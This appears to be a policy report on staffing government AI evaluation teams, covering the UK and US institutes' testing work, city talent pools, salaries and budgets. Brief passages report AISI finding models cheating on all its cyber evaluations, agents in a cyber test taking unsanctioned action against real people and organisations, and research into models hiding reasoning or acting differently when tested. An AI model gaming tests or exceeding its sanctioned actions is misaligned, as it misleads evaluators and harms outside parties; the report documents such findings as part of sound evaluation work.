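# Local machine-learning talent and the staffing of government AI evaluation teams

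## What government model evaluators do and who employs them

Government AI evaluation teams are technical staff in public bodies who test advanced AI models. The model evaluators on these teams design, run and interpret tests of what a model can do, how much harm someone could do with it, and how well its safeguards hold. The models come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain opened its AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute) in November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

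Most people who know how to test AI models well work for the companies that make them or for universities, and they live in a handful of cities. A government near one of these cities may find evaluators more easily than other governments, depending on what the work involves.

### One test, from access to finding

In April 2026 the UK institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyber-attacks. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and kept it from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the tasks, the number of attempts and the results.

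The institute needs access to a model to test it, and no British law obliges a developer to grant that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute depends on goodwill. The evidence about access to Mythos Preview is thin. A law firm's commentary, Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, reports that the institute had early access, which at least fits its usual practice.

Evaluators need more access to a model than an ordinary user account provides. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists what they need: a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests; the ability to switch off other safeguards; the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on chosen examples; and regular talks with the company's own testers. They need this access because a model that refuses to write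 an attack may still be able to write one, and a determined attacker may find a way past the refusal.

Evaluators do much of their work before the model arrives. Under the routine AISI described in 2024, staff write and review the tasks, scoring rules, points of comparison and a draft of the report in advance, leaving only the final prompts and settings open. They call this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. It also saves time, which matters when a company is about to release a product. At the time, the quickest automated checks took one to two weeks, including the write-up, and the deepest work, in which human experts attacked the model by hand, took several weeks. No government could recruit staff that quickly, so evaluators have to be in post already.

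The institute tested Mythos Preview on two kinds of task. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text, so a computer can score the result. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack combines many, so the institute had also built a cyber range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover of the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

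Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI also noted that the range had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore showed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when given access to the network. It did not establish whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

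Three successes in ten attempts are weak evidence by themselves. They are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, by a standard formula (the Wilson interval). A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from three to six could easily be luck, but the first ever solution of Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss.

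In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A high score can therefore mean that a model found a shortcut rather than that it has the skill, so someone has to read the transcripts to check.

At the end, the institute sends its findings to the developer and to officials, and publishes some of them. AISI says it cannot publish everything because results often contain sensitive material.

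### The jobs inside a test

The institute recruits for two main roles, though in practice people move between them. According to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed in September 2026, research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems needed to run the experiments at scale. In a test like that of Mythos Preview, a scientist would decide that isolated puzzles no longer measured enough, and an engineer would build a simulated network and keep long attempts running on it without a breakdown.

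Red-teamers act as attackers. Some try to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and others write software that does this automatically. In February 2026, for example, AISI published a technique that generates attacks against the best-defended systems.

Cyber and biology specialists know what real harm would require, so they write tasks and marking schemes and judge answers that a computer cannot mark alone. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes teams that pair cyber experts with AI experts to probe a model by hand, because quick automated tests often underestimate what it can do.

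Statisticians, or measurement scientists, decide how many attempts a test needs and how much confidence its results justify. The British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published one week after the model's release, gave the results with 95% confidence intervals.

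The UK institute, AISI, advertises separately for security engineers, in postings such as *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. In 2026, AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and in October described the changes it had made to its test environment.

A government can find many of these people outside the current and former staff of frontier developers. Biologists come from laboratories, cyber specialists from security firms and intelligence agencies, and statisticians from almost anywhere. A government can also buy in part of the expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the company Scale AI built a chemistry test for the US government's testing centre. The government chose the subject, experts curated 600 questions,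 and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

The scientists, engineers and red-teamers who work on the model itself need experience that few people have. Drawing out a new model's full capabilities, which evaluators call elicitation, takes practice with large models, fine-tuning, and the software "scaffolding" that lets a model use tools. People who have built safeguards can attack them faster. Staff at a frontier developer get all this experience daily, on unreleased models and with more computing power than any university has.

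People mostly gain this experience inside frontier developers, but not only there. The advertisement asks for hands-on research with large language models or broader experience of developing them, and a good academic group can supply the first. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading openly downloadable models performed at cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A doctoral student can therefore now practise on something fairly close to the frontier, though not on the newest model with its safeguards off.

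### The public bodies that employ them

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025. Its directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests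 models under voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It formally reports to the director of NIST. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials as saying that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

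Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within its federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It is often confused with the American body, which is also abbreviated CAISI.

France announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025. It is more a joint programme of existing organisations than a new institution. Its members include the national cybersecurity agency and the computer-science institute Inria. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

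South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, just south of Seoul, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024 within its digital-policy department. Unlike the UK institute and the US centre, which rely on developers' consent, the office is a regulator. It needs evaluators to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

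### A simple model of team size

This report tests the explanation that a government can staff an evaluation team because there is a talent cluster nearby, meaning a city or region where many machine-learning researchers work close together in companies, universities and institutes. The explanation is appealing because people with good jobs, partners and children are reluctant to move across the world, especially for a public salary.

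It helps to write down what else would have to hold. The formula below is an aid to thought and not a published result:

**team size = the smaller of (B ÷ c) and (N × r × e × a)**

The first term is the number of posts the government can pay for. *B* is the yearly staff budget, and *c* is the yearly cost of one person, including pension and other employment costs. The second term is the number of people the government could recruit. *N* is the number of researchers in the local pool, and *r* is the share who have recently built, tested or attacked large AI models, so *N* × *r* is the pool with relevant experience, or the relevant pool. *e* is the share of the relevant pool whom the rules allow the government to hire, given their citizenship and security clearance. *a* is the share of those people who would take the job at the pay offered.

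Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. For example, if most machine-learning researchers in a city are citizens but most of those with frontier experience are not, using the citywide figure for *e* will badly overstate supply.

Three invented cities show how the terms interact. In each, a post costs $250,000 a year and 5% of researchers have relevant experience.

| City | Researchers | Relevant pool | Eligible | Would accept | Available recruits | Posts in budget | Team |
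|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 500 | 30% | 10% | 15 | 80 | 15 |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 90% | 30% | 27 | 80 | 27 |
| C | 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 30% | 135 | 20 | 20 |

City A has five times as many researchers as City B, but its evaluation team is only a little over half the size because citizenship rules and better offers elsewhere remove nearly all of those researchers from the hiring pool. City C already has more recruits than it has money to hire, so doubling its number of researchers would not enlarge its team.

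Raising pay has opposite effects on the two halves of the formula. It increases the acceptance rate, *a*, but also the cost per person, *c*, so the same budget covers fewer posts. If City A doubled its cost per person to $500,000 and acceptance rose from 10% to 25%, the budget would cover 40 posts and about 37 people would accept, so the team would more than double on the same budget. With a fixed budget, the best salary is the one at which the number of posts roughly equals the number of willing recruits. A government with rigid pay scales cannot adjust salaries to reach that level.

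Put this way, the local-talent explanation holds if governments mostly run out of recruits before they run out of money, and if differences in *N* matter more than differences in eligibility and acceptance. The US centre is an immediate difficulty for this explanation, because a shortage of local talent is plainly not what limits it. It has an office in downtown San Francisco, among the frontier developers, yet NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* showed none of its six teams hiring at the end of September 2026, and the centre employs only US citizens.

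The formula treats evaluators as interchangeable, but ten red-teamers without a biologist make a poor biology team. It also ignores how quickly a team hires and how long people stay. A team that hires ten people a year and keeps each for two years will level off at about twenty, even if many more would accept a job.

*N* may be the least certain term, because a government can partly choose what counts as "local". In May 2024 AISI announced plans for a San Francisco office, so researchers willing to work there could join the British team without living near London.

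## How many researchers each city has, and how few have the needed experience

The number of researchers near an evaluation team, *N* in the formula, depends on whom one counts. Two recent counts cover the United States and Canada. One includes about 252,000 people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models, and the other includes 751,000 technology workers who list AI skills on LinkedIn. An evaluation team draws on a much smaller group than either for its core technical jobs, and nobody has counted that group directly.

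### What each count includes

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two choices behind any count of AI workers: which jobs are AI jobs, and which visible sign (an occupation, a job title, a listed skill) identifies the people who hold them. In practice, analysts often use the sign as the definition and count anyone with an AI skill as an AI worker.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes figures from the data company Zeki, which found 658,000 "authors and inventors" in 21 countries, excluding China. Zeki sets a fairly high bar, since it looks for people with a record of contributing to AI research, data or models. Someone who writes papers on medical imaging qualifies as readily as someone who trains language models, and health care, computer vision and software engineering are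 among the most common specialities. Zeki covers people in companies and academic institutions, so it may well miss the staff of government bodies and independent non-profits, where quite a few model evaluators work. It could also miss an engineer who keeps huge training runs going but never publishes.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, draws on the public career profiles of 1.6 million AI professionals and uses a language model to sort them into three tiers. The lowest tier is people who know about AI but do other work, the middle is software and data professionals, and the top is "AI researchers and engineers", who work directly with deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind nearly all modern AI). The top tier comes closest to what an evaluation team needs.

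The sorting is rough, though. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), which introduced the scheme, reports that the language model classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly. With so small a test, the true accuracy could be from about 71% to 87%. Profiles also represent some countries better than others, as Interface acknowledges, because privacy concerns and local custom affect how many people publish one. Interface found that South Korea had the highest share of deep-learning specialists of any country it examined, 27% of the AI workforce, but this may partly reflect which Koreans keep an international profile.

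Using LinkedIn data, the property company CBRE counted 751,000 technology workers with AI skills in *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), 45% more than a year before. An earlier edition had about 327,000. Some of this growth is real, but the number of people who can train or attack a large model has surely not risen that fast. Much of the rise probably comes from people adding AI skills to their profiles as employers start asking for them. CBRE's data is still very useful because it gives a count for each city.

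Another way to measure local talent is to count the people who publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. A paper accepted by reviewers is better evidence of research ability than a skill claimed on a profile, and it shows what the person worked on. But published totals often count papers rather than people. Stanford HAI credits a paper to every country in which one of its authors has an affiliation, so a collaboration between London and Paris adds one to both the British and the French totals. Secrecy is a worse problem. Industry produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, and several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their models or how long they trained them, so the people with the most relevant experience may publish the least.

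### National totals

Zeki's data allow the cleanest comparison between the five countries, because one company applied one definition to all of them.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net migration per month | Net migration per year | A team of 100 as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | +26.0 | +312 | 0.05% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | +5.2 | +62 | 0.3% |
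| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | −7.1 | −85 | 0.3% |
| France | 18,820 | 27.5 | +0.1 | +1 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 5,960 | about 11.5 | −1.8 | −21 | 1.7% |

Stanford HAI charts only the leading countries per head and leaves South Korea out, so South Korea's per-head figure here is 5,960 divided by a population of about 51.7 million. The migration chart gives a "12-month rolling average" without naming the unit. The figures are almost certainly people per month, because every value is a multiple of one-twelfth, as it would be if Zeki had counted people over a year and divided by 12. The yearly column is based on that reading.

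The last column shows that every government in the table has enough AI researchers in total to staff a team, which rules out the simplest version of the local-talent explanation. A team of 100 would take about one in every 2,200 American authors and inventors, and even in South Korea it would take fewer than one in fifty. Any shortage must therefore arise later in the formula, from a lack of experience, eligibility or willingness.

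Counting models gives a quite different ranking. South Korea has about a sixth as many authors and inventors as Britain, yet Stanford HAI credits it with five notable models in 2025, compared with one each for Britain, France and Canada. Four of the Korean models came from one company, LG AI Research. The British figure is misleading because Stanford HAI lists the work of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under Google, an American company. Still, the Korean case suggests that a fairly small research community can include a good number of people who have built large models.

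### Who is moving where

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. In its chapter summary, *Research and Development* (2026), the chart beside this claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

The decline is believable, but the size of the latest drop may be overstated because people are slow to update their career profiles after a move. Zeki smooths the data over 12 months and assumes that anyone without a newer entry still lives where they last did. A researcher who moved from Toronto to San Francisco in mid-2025 but didn't update their profile would still be counted in Toronto. These delays make recent migration look lower than it was, though they are unlikely to account for a fall of 80%. Stanford HAI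 also found that departures from the United States had declined along with arrivals, so researchers seem to be moving less in general.

These flows are small compared with the totals, which matters more for staffing. Canada's net loss of about 85 people in 2025 is under 0.3% of its authors and inventors. The loss would matter much more if it were mostly people with experience of large models, who have the most to gain from a job in California. Zeki's national figures don't show whether it is.

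Interface reports much larger changes. According to the news service Science|Business, it found that France lost 45% of its AI researchers and engineers in 2025, while Germany gained 65%, the Netherlands 87% and Italy 117%. Siddhi Pal, who co-wrote the study, said that Paris had been Europe's AI hub in 2024 and that Germany and the Netherlands were now becoming major destinations for talent. Her co-author Catherine Schneider said that French companies were hiring less, and suggested that some start-ups had left for the United States as the French scene matured.

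Science|Business cautions that some of these changes may be due to methodology, and there are good reasons to take this seriously. Germany's count rose 65% to just over 17,000, an increase of nearly 7,000 people in about a year. According to Zeki, Germany lost about 29 people to migration in 2025. New graduates and people changing jobs could explain some of the increase, but hardly most of it. For France, Zeki's figures show arrivals and departures almost exactly equal. The workforce dataset used in Interface's two studies also shrank, from 659 million people to 616 million. And when a language model misplaces about one profile in five, a modest change in how people describe their jobs could move many of them between tiers.

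Some independent evidence suggests that France has become less attractive. Interface cites provisional French figures showing that long-term talent visas fell 7.9% in 2025 and visas for salaried workers, in technology and elsewhere, fell 15.9%. But visas for "skills and talent", a category that includes scientists, rose 1.4%. France's appeal has probably declined somewhat, but a government planning a team in Paris should not assume that nearly half the local specialists have left.

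### Counts for the six cities

London, Paris, the San Francisco Bay Area and the Toronto-Waterloo corridor have technology workforces of similar size, but they differ much more in AI talent. CBRE's *Toronto-Waterloo Corridor Is One of The World's Biggest Tech Talent Markets* (2024) puts each technology workforce at between 300,000 and 500,000 people.

By CBRE's 2026 count, the Bay Area has nearly 99,000 workers with AI skills, about a quarter of its technology workforce. Interface ranks San Francisco first in the world for density of AI researchers and engineers, with 3.34 per 1,000 inhabitants.

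Toronto has nearly 24,000 AI workers, according to *Toronto's AI Advantage* (Wolfe, Bhada and Vinodrai, 2026), a study of the city's AI industry. This is the fourth-largest AI talent pool in North America.

The best available figure for London is weaker. The investment firm Sequoia Capital estimates that the city has around 20,000 engineers with some AI expertise, more than double any other European city, but gives no date. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a job-vacancy analysis on the British government's website, found that London and the South East had 60% of British vacancies for AI experts in 2023. As a rough check, if researchers live where the vacancies are, London and the South East have 60% of Zeki's British total, or about 20,600. The close match is partly luck, because the definitions differ and the South East includes Oxford.

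Montreal, Paris and Seoul have no reliable figure of this kind. CBRE counts 176,900 technology workers of all kinds in Montreal and reports that Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver together have 60% of Canada's AI workers, but that figure does not show Montreal's own share. Paris is not among the 25 metropolitan areas with the most AI professionals in Interface's study, although Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin are. That ranking comes from the same data as the doubtful French decline, and it seems inconsistent with Interface's own description of Paris as home to dozens of AI laboratories. The only figure for Seoul is the national total of 5,960, which is likely too low if Koreans are harder to find through international career data.

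### From the talent cluster to the relevant pool

A city's machine-learning talent includes engineers who teach self-driving cars to recognise cyclists and bank teams that detect fraud, but government AI evaluation teams need people who have recently worked on large AI models. Whether someone has that experience depends on where they have worked, so a city's employers matter more than the number of people there who list AI as a skill.

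The Bay Area has more of these employers than anywhere else. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and xAI have large operations nearby. Berkeley has METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous capabilities and how to control models. The university there also has its own safety researchers, and Stanford is an hour to the south.

London has Google DeepMind's headquarters, offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. University College London and Imperial College have strong machine-learning groups, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train.

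Cohere is Toronto's most important developer of large language models. The University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a publicly and privately funded research centre, supply much of the city's research talent, and the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute works on AI safety and ethics. Montreal has Mila, an academic institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, and LawZero, a safety non-profit he launched in 2025. Paris has Mistral AI, a developer of large models, as well as researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and the national computer-science institute Inria. In Seoul, LG AI Research, the internet company Naver and the start-up Upstage all train large language models, and Seoul National University educates many of the people who work on them.

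Developers rarely publish staff numbers, let alone numbers by city and role, so we cannot simply add up the research staff of these employers. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* collects figures reported by companies and journalists, and warns that they are not directly comparable. OpenAI's total includes many support staff, while Google DeepMind's may leave out the Google employees who do equivalent work. To estimate recent headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI had to assume that both had kept growing at the pace of the previous six months. Headcounts also include many people who would be of no use to an evaluation team. Epoch AI found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips, and a growing number of technical jobs at the leading laboratories in which staff help clients deploy AI.

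The estimates below therefore combine the published counts with guesses about the share of people who have relevant experience. The estimate for any one city could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

| City | Broad count of AI workers | Relevant pool, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | nearly 99,000 | 1,400–5,600 |
| London | about 20,000 | 500–2,000 |
| Seoul | no sound figure | 200–900 |
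| Paris | no sound figure | 200–800 |
| Toronto | nearly 24,000 | 100–400 |
| Montreal | no sound figure | 50–300 |

Interface's densities imply that about one in seven AI professionals in San Francisco is a researcher or engineer in the top tier. One-seventh of CBRE's 99,000 for the Bay Area is about 14,000. Many of them work on robots, cars, advertising or medical images. If 10% to 40% have recent hands-on experience with large general-purpose models, the relevant pool is 1,400 to 5,600 people. The top of that range would fit a region where several frontier developers each have a large technical staff.

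Interface says Germany, with 17,000 top-tier people, is closing in on the United Kingdom, so the British figure must be somewhat higher. Using 17,000 as a low estimate for the UK, and assuming 60% of them are in London and the South East, gives about 10,000 people there. If 5% to 20% of those have the needed experience, that leaves 500 to 2,000. The share is lower than in the Bay Area because London has one frontier developer's headquarters and a few branch offices.

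Toronto allows a more direct estimate because Wolfe and colleagues give staff numbers for some of the main employers. They put the Vector Institute at over 960 researchers in one passage and over 700 in another. If 5% to 20% of them work on large models, that is roughly 35 to 190 people. The AI groups at two banks, RBC Borealis and TD's Layer 6, have 550 and more than 200 people, but most of their work is presumably financial, so they might add at most 40 more. If Cohere and the smaller companies have another 50 to 200, the total is about 85 to 430.

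The other three estimates are even rougher. Montreal's is a little below Toronto's because Mila is broadly comparable to Vector, but Montreal has no language-model developer of Cohere's size. The estimate for Paris is 1% to 4% of France's authors and inventors. Seoul's is 3% to 15% of South Korea's. The share is higher for Seoul because several Korean companies train their own large models and the national count may be too low.

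Toronto and London have about the same broad count of AI workers, with Toronto's if anything larger, but London has perhaps five times as many people with relevant experience. The two cities therefore differ much more in *r* (the share with relevant experience) than in *N*. Ranking them by number of AI workers would put them in the wrong order for staffing evaluation teams.

The pool of experienced researchers is smaller still. Wolfe and colleagues found that Toronto has too few mid-level and senior people, so growing companies have to recruit from the United States. A new evaluation team needs at least a few people who have run large experiments, and in Toronto it would compete for them with companies that already cannot find enough.

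How much this matters depends on the size of team a government wants. Suppose it wants an evaluation team of 100, of whom 50 need experience with large models and the rest come from fields such as biology, security and statistics. If one in ten of the people in each city with large-model experience were both eligible and willing to join, London could supply exactly 50 at the bottom of its range (10% of 500), and the Bay Area could easily supply enough. Toronto could supply only 40 even at the top of its range (10% of 400). Adding Montreal would bring Canada's total to between 15 and 70.

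A team of 20 needs only ten people with this experience. At the same one-in-ten rate, Toronto could provide them even if its pool is as small as 100, and Paris and Seoul could each provide twice as many. The local pool can therefore limit how quickly a government builds a large team, but it should not prevent it from hiring ten people. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, though, and citizenship rules or a low salary could push it far lower anywhere, including the Bay Area.

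## Pay, hiring rules and citizenship

Researchers with the right experience join a government team only if they accept the salary, get through the hiring process, and meet the rules on citizenship and security. Like low pay, slow hiring lowers the acceptance rate (*a* in the formula), because people with other offers do not wait. Britain and the United States are the easiest countries to compare because both advertise evaluation jobs in detail.

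### Salaries in London, Washington and San Francisco

The UK's AI Security Institute pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, lists the full pay scale. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", and the institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base.

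| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £10,800 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £12,800 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | about £20,700 |

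The allowance roughly doubles the base pay of technical staff. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base and differ only in the allowance. Paying part of the salary as an allowance also saves the institute money on pensions. At level 7 it contributes about £20,700 a year, while the same rate on the full salary would cost £42,000.

Few recruits start at the £145,000 pay ceiling. The advertised post was on a team studying whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. The institute expected to fill it at level 4, or at level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

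American salaries have almost the same ceiling. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, converts £145,000 to about $195,000. Most US federal staff are paid on the General Schedule, which was capped at $195,200 in 2025. The US centre's parent agency, NIST, has its own pay bands but kept to the same limit. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from December 2025, advertised a job for an AI research scientist at the centre, in Washington or San Francisco, with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200.

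At The Star's exchange rate, level 4 pay in London is about $114,000 to $128,000, near the bottom of the American range. The UK institute therefore did not build its team by paying more than the US government. Its pay may still be more competitive in its local market, because AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco.

The federal pay ceiling holds salaries down most in expensive cities. It rose slightly to $197,200 in 2026, according to *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. In the Bay Area, someone in the top grade, GS-15, starts at $184,950 and reaches the ceiling at the third of ten steps. If pay kept rising by the same amount at each step, the tenth would pay about $240,000. The government adds 46.34% to basic pay in the Bay Area to reflect the local labour market, but the ceiling is national, so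 the most senior people on the scale earn no more in San Francisco than in Washington.

Agencies have some ways to offer more than the standard salary. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, lists bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. Total pay, including bonuses, is normally capped at $250,600, but OPM can let an agency exceed the cap by granting "critical position pay" for a particular job. NIST can also appoint senior scientists outside the ordinary grades.

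Frontier developers pay far more than this. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for a software engineer in the industry at more than $500,000 a year, about 2.5 times the 2026 federal limit. An engineer earning that much would lose more than half their income by joining the US centre. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, and the page cited covers Anthropic. It probably includes a lot of company stock, whose value can change considerably, and it is a poor guide to pay in London. Salvador and colleagues also cite reports that Meta offered one person a package worth $1.5 billion, though a government does not need to recruit that person.

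Elsewhere, the pay gap depends on which organisation employs the evaluator. Evaluators in Canada, France and South Korea will normally be paid on the scale of the department, institute or laboratory they work for, unless someone obtains an exception. The European Commission uses EU-wide scales, pays allowances to people who move abroad, and deducts an EU tax from salaries in place of national income tax. The gap is smaller where local developers pay less than Anthropic, which should help recruitment in Montreal or Paris, though researchers in either city can also apply for jobs in California.

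### Why some people accept less

The UK's AI Security Institute offers some things that a developer cannot. Its staff work with unreleased models and reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model writes before answering) from several companies, while a developer's employees mostly see their own company's. The institute also promises "ample compute", freedom from product deadlines, chances to publish, and direct influence on government. One drawback for researchers who care about how models are built is that, according to The Star, the institute's staff do not receive information about how the leading models are trained.

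Many people also treat the job as temporary. Some staff described their time at the institute to The Star as a government "tour of duty". An engineer who leaves a $500,000 job for one at $197,200 gives up about $600,000 before tax over two years, compared with about $6 million over twenty. A couple of years in government may also help their later career. However, the government has to recruit more often when staff stay only briefly.

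Recruiters naturally stress mission and access, so people's job choices are better evidence. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, joined after Harvard rather than take a technology job in San Francisco. The Star adds that many of his colleagues turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but it gives no number, and reporters who visit an institute meet the people who accepted its offers. The best evidence is the institute's staff of about 100, which includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nearly all of the staff are paid less than $200,000, so some experienced people clearly will work for that, though it is unknown how many others declined.

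The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places about 1,000 technologists a year in government agencies for up to two years, gives less direct evidence. It pays between $150,000 and $200,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025). Salvador and colleagues report more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, or about 35 for every place. However, expressing interest takes little effort, and the programme mainly seeks people early in their careers to modernise government systems. The response shows that many technologists would consider a federal salary, but it is weak evidence about people who already have senior jobs at frontier developers.

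The government may have better data of its own. An agency that wants special permission to hire quickly can support its case by showing OPM how many job offers it made and how many candidates declined. For evaluation jobs, those numbers would measure *a* directly. Without them, the evidence is mostly testimony. For example, FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House hearing that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

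Conditions inside the US centre probably make it harder to staff. ABC News reported in November 2026 that staff had been leaving, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that it had no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. A researcher might accept half the pay for interesting work and a chance to publish it, but is less likely to do so if the centre no longer publishes.

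### What a fixed budget buys

The US centre's small budget would limit the size of its team even if every candidate accepted. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what the centre would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration has given it. IFP multiplied a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio close to the one in NIST's own budget. That gives about $350,000 per person per year.

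IFP put the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at $15 million. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The $15 million would pay for about 43 people at $350,000 each if the centre bought nothing else.

IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings total spending to about $1.30 for every dollar of staff costs. The table applies the same method to several budgets.

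| Yearly budget | Origin | Staff if the centre buys nothing else | Staff after IFP's other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation alone | about 29 | about 22 |
| $15 million | appropriation plus loan | about 43 | about 33 |
| $20 million | House committee bill | about 57 | about 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | about 74 | about 57 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | about 240 | about 185 |
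| $100 million | amendment withdrawn in committee | about 286 | about 220 |

These totals include managers and support staff. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, so a team of 33 would have about 28 to 30 technical people. The cost per person is an average, which IFP acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The extra 10% for overheads may double-count some costs that the 1.8 multiplier already covers. If so, the last column is slightly too low.

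IFP thinks that with $26 million the centre could run basic evaluations of the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign AI, but would have little time for industry or international partners. With $84 million, it could do everything the administration has asked for, but only about $38 million would go directly to building tests, running them and monitoring the field. That would cover roughly 110 people if all of it paid for staff. The rest of the $84 million would pay for standards diplomacy, outreach, management, contractors and computing.

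A small budget also makes high salaries a poor solution. If the centre matched the $500,000 that a developer pays and its other costs per person stayed the same, each post would cost about $656,000, and $10 million would fund at most 15 people. The centre might hire better people, but 15 would be too few to cover cyber, biology, chemistry and agent security. ABC News puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget.

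Congress has considered both limits. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the bill's limit on the number of "critical technical experts". PolicyRisk, summarising what appears to be the same bill, puts that limit at 15 people, whom the centre could pay at high executive rates.

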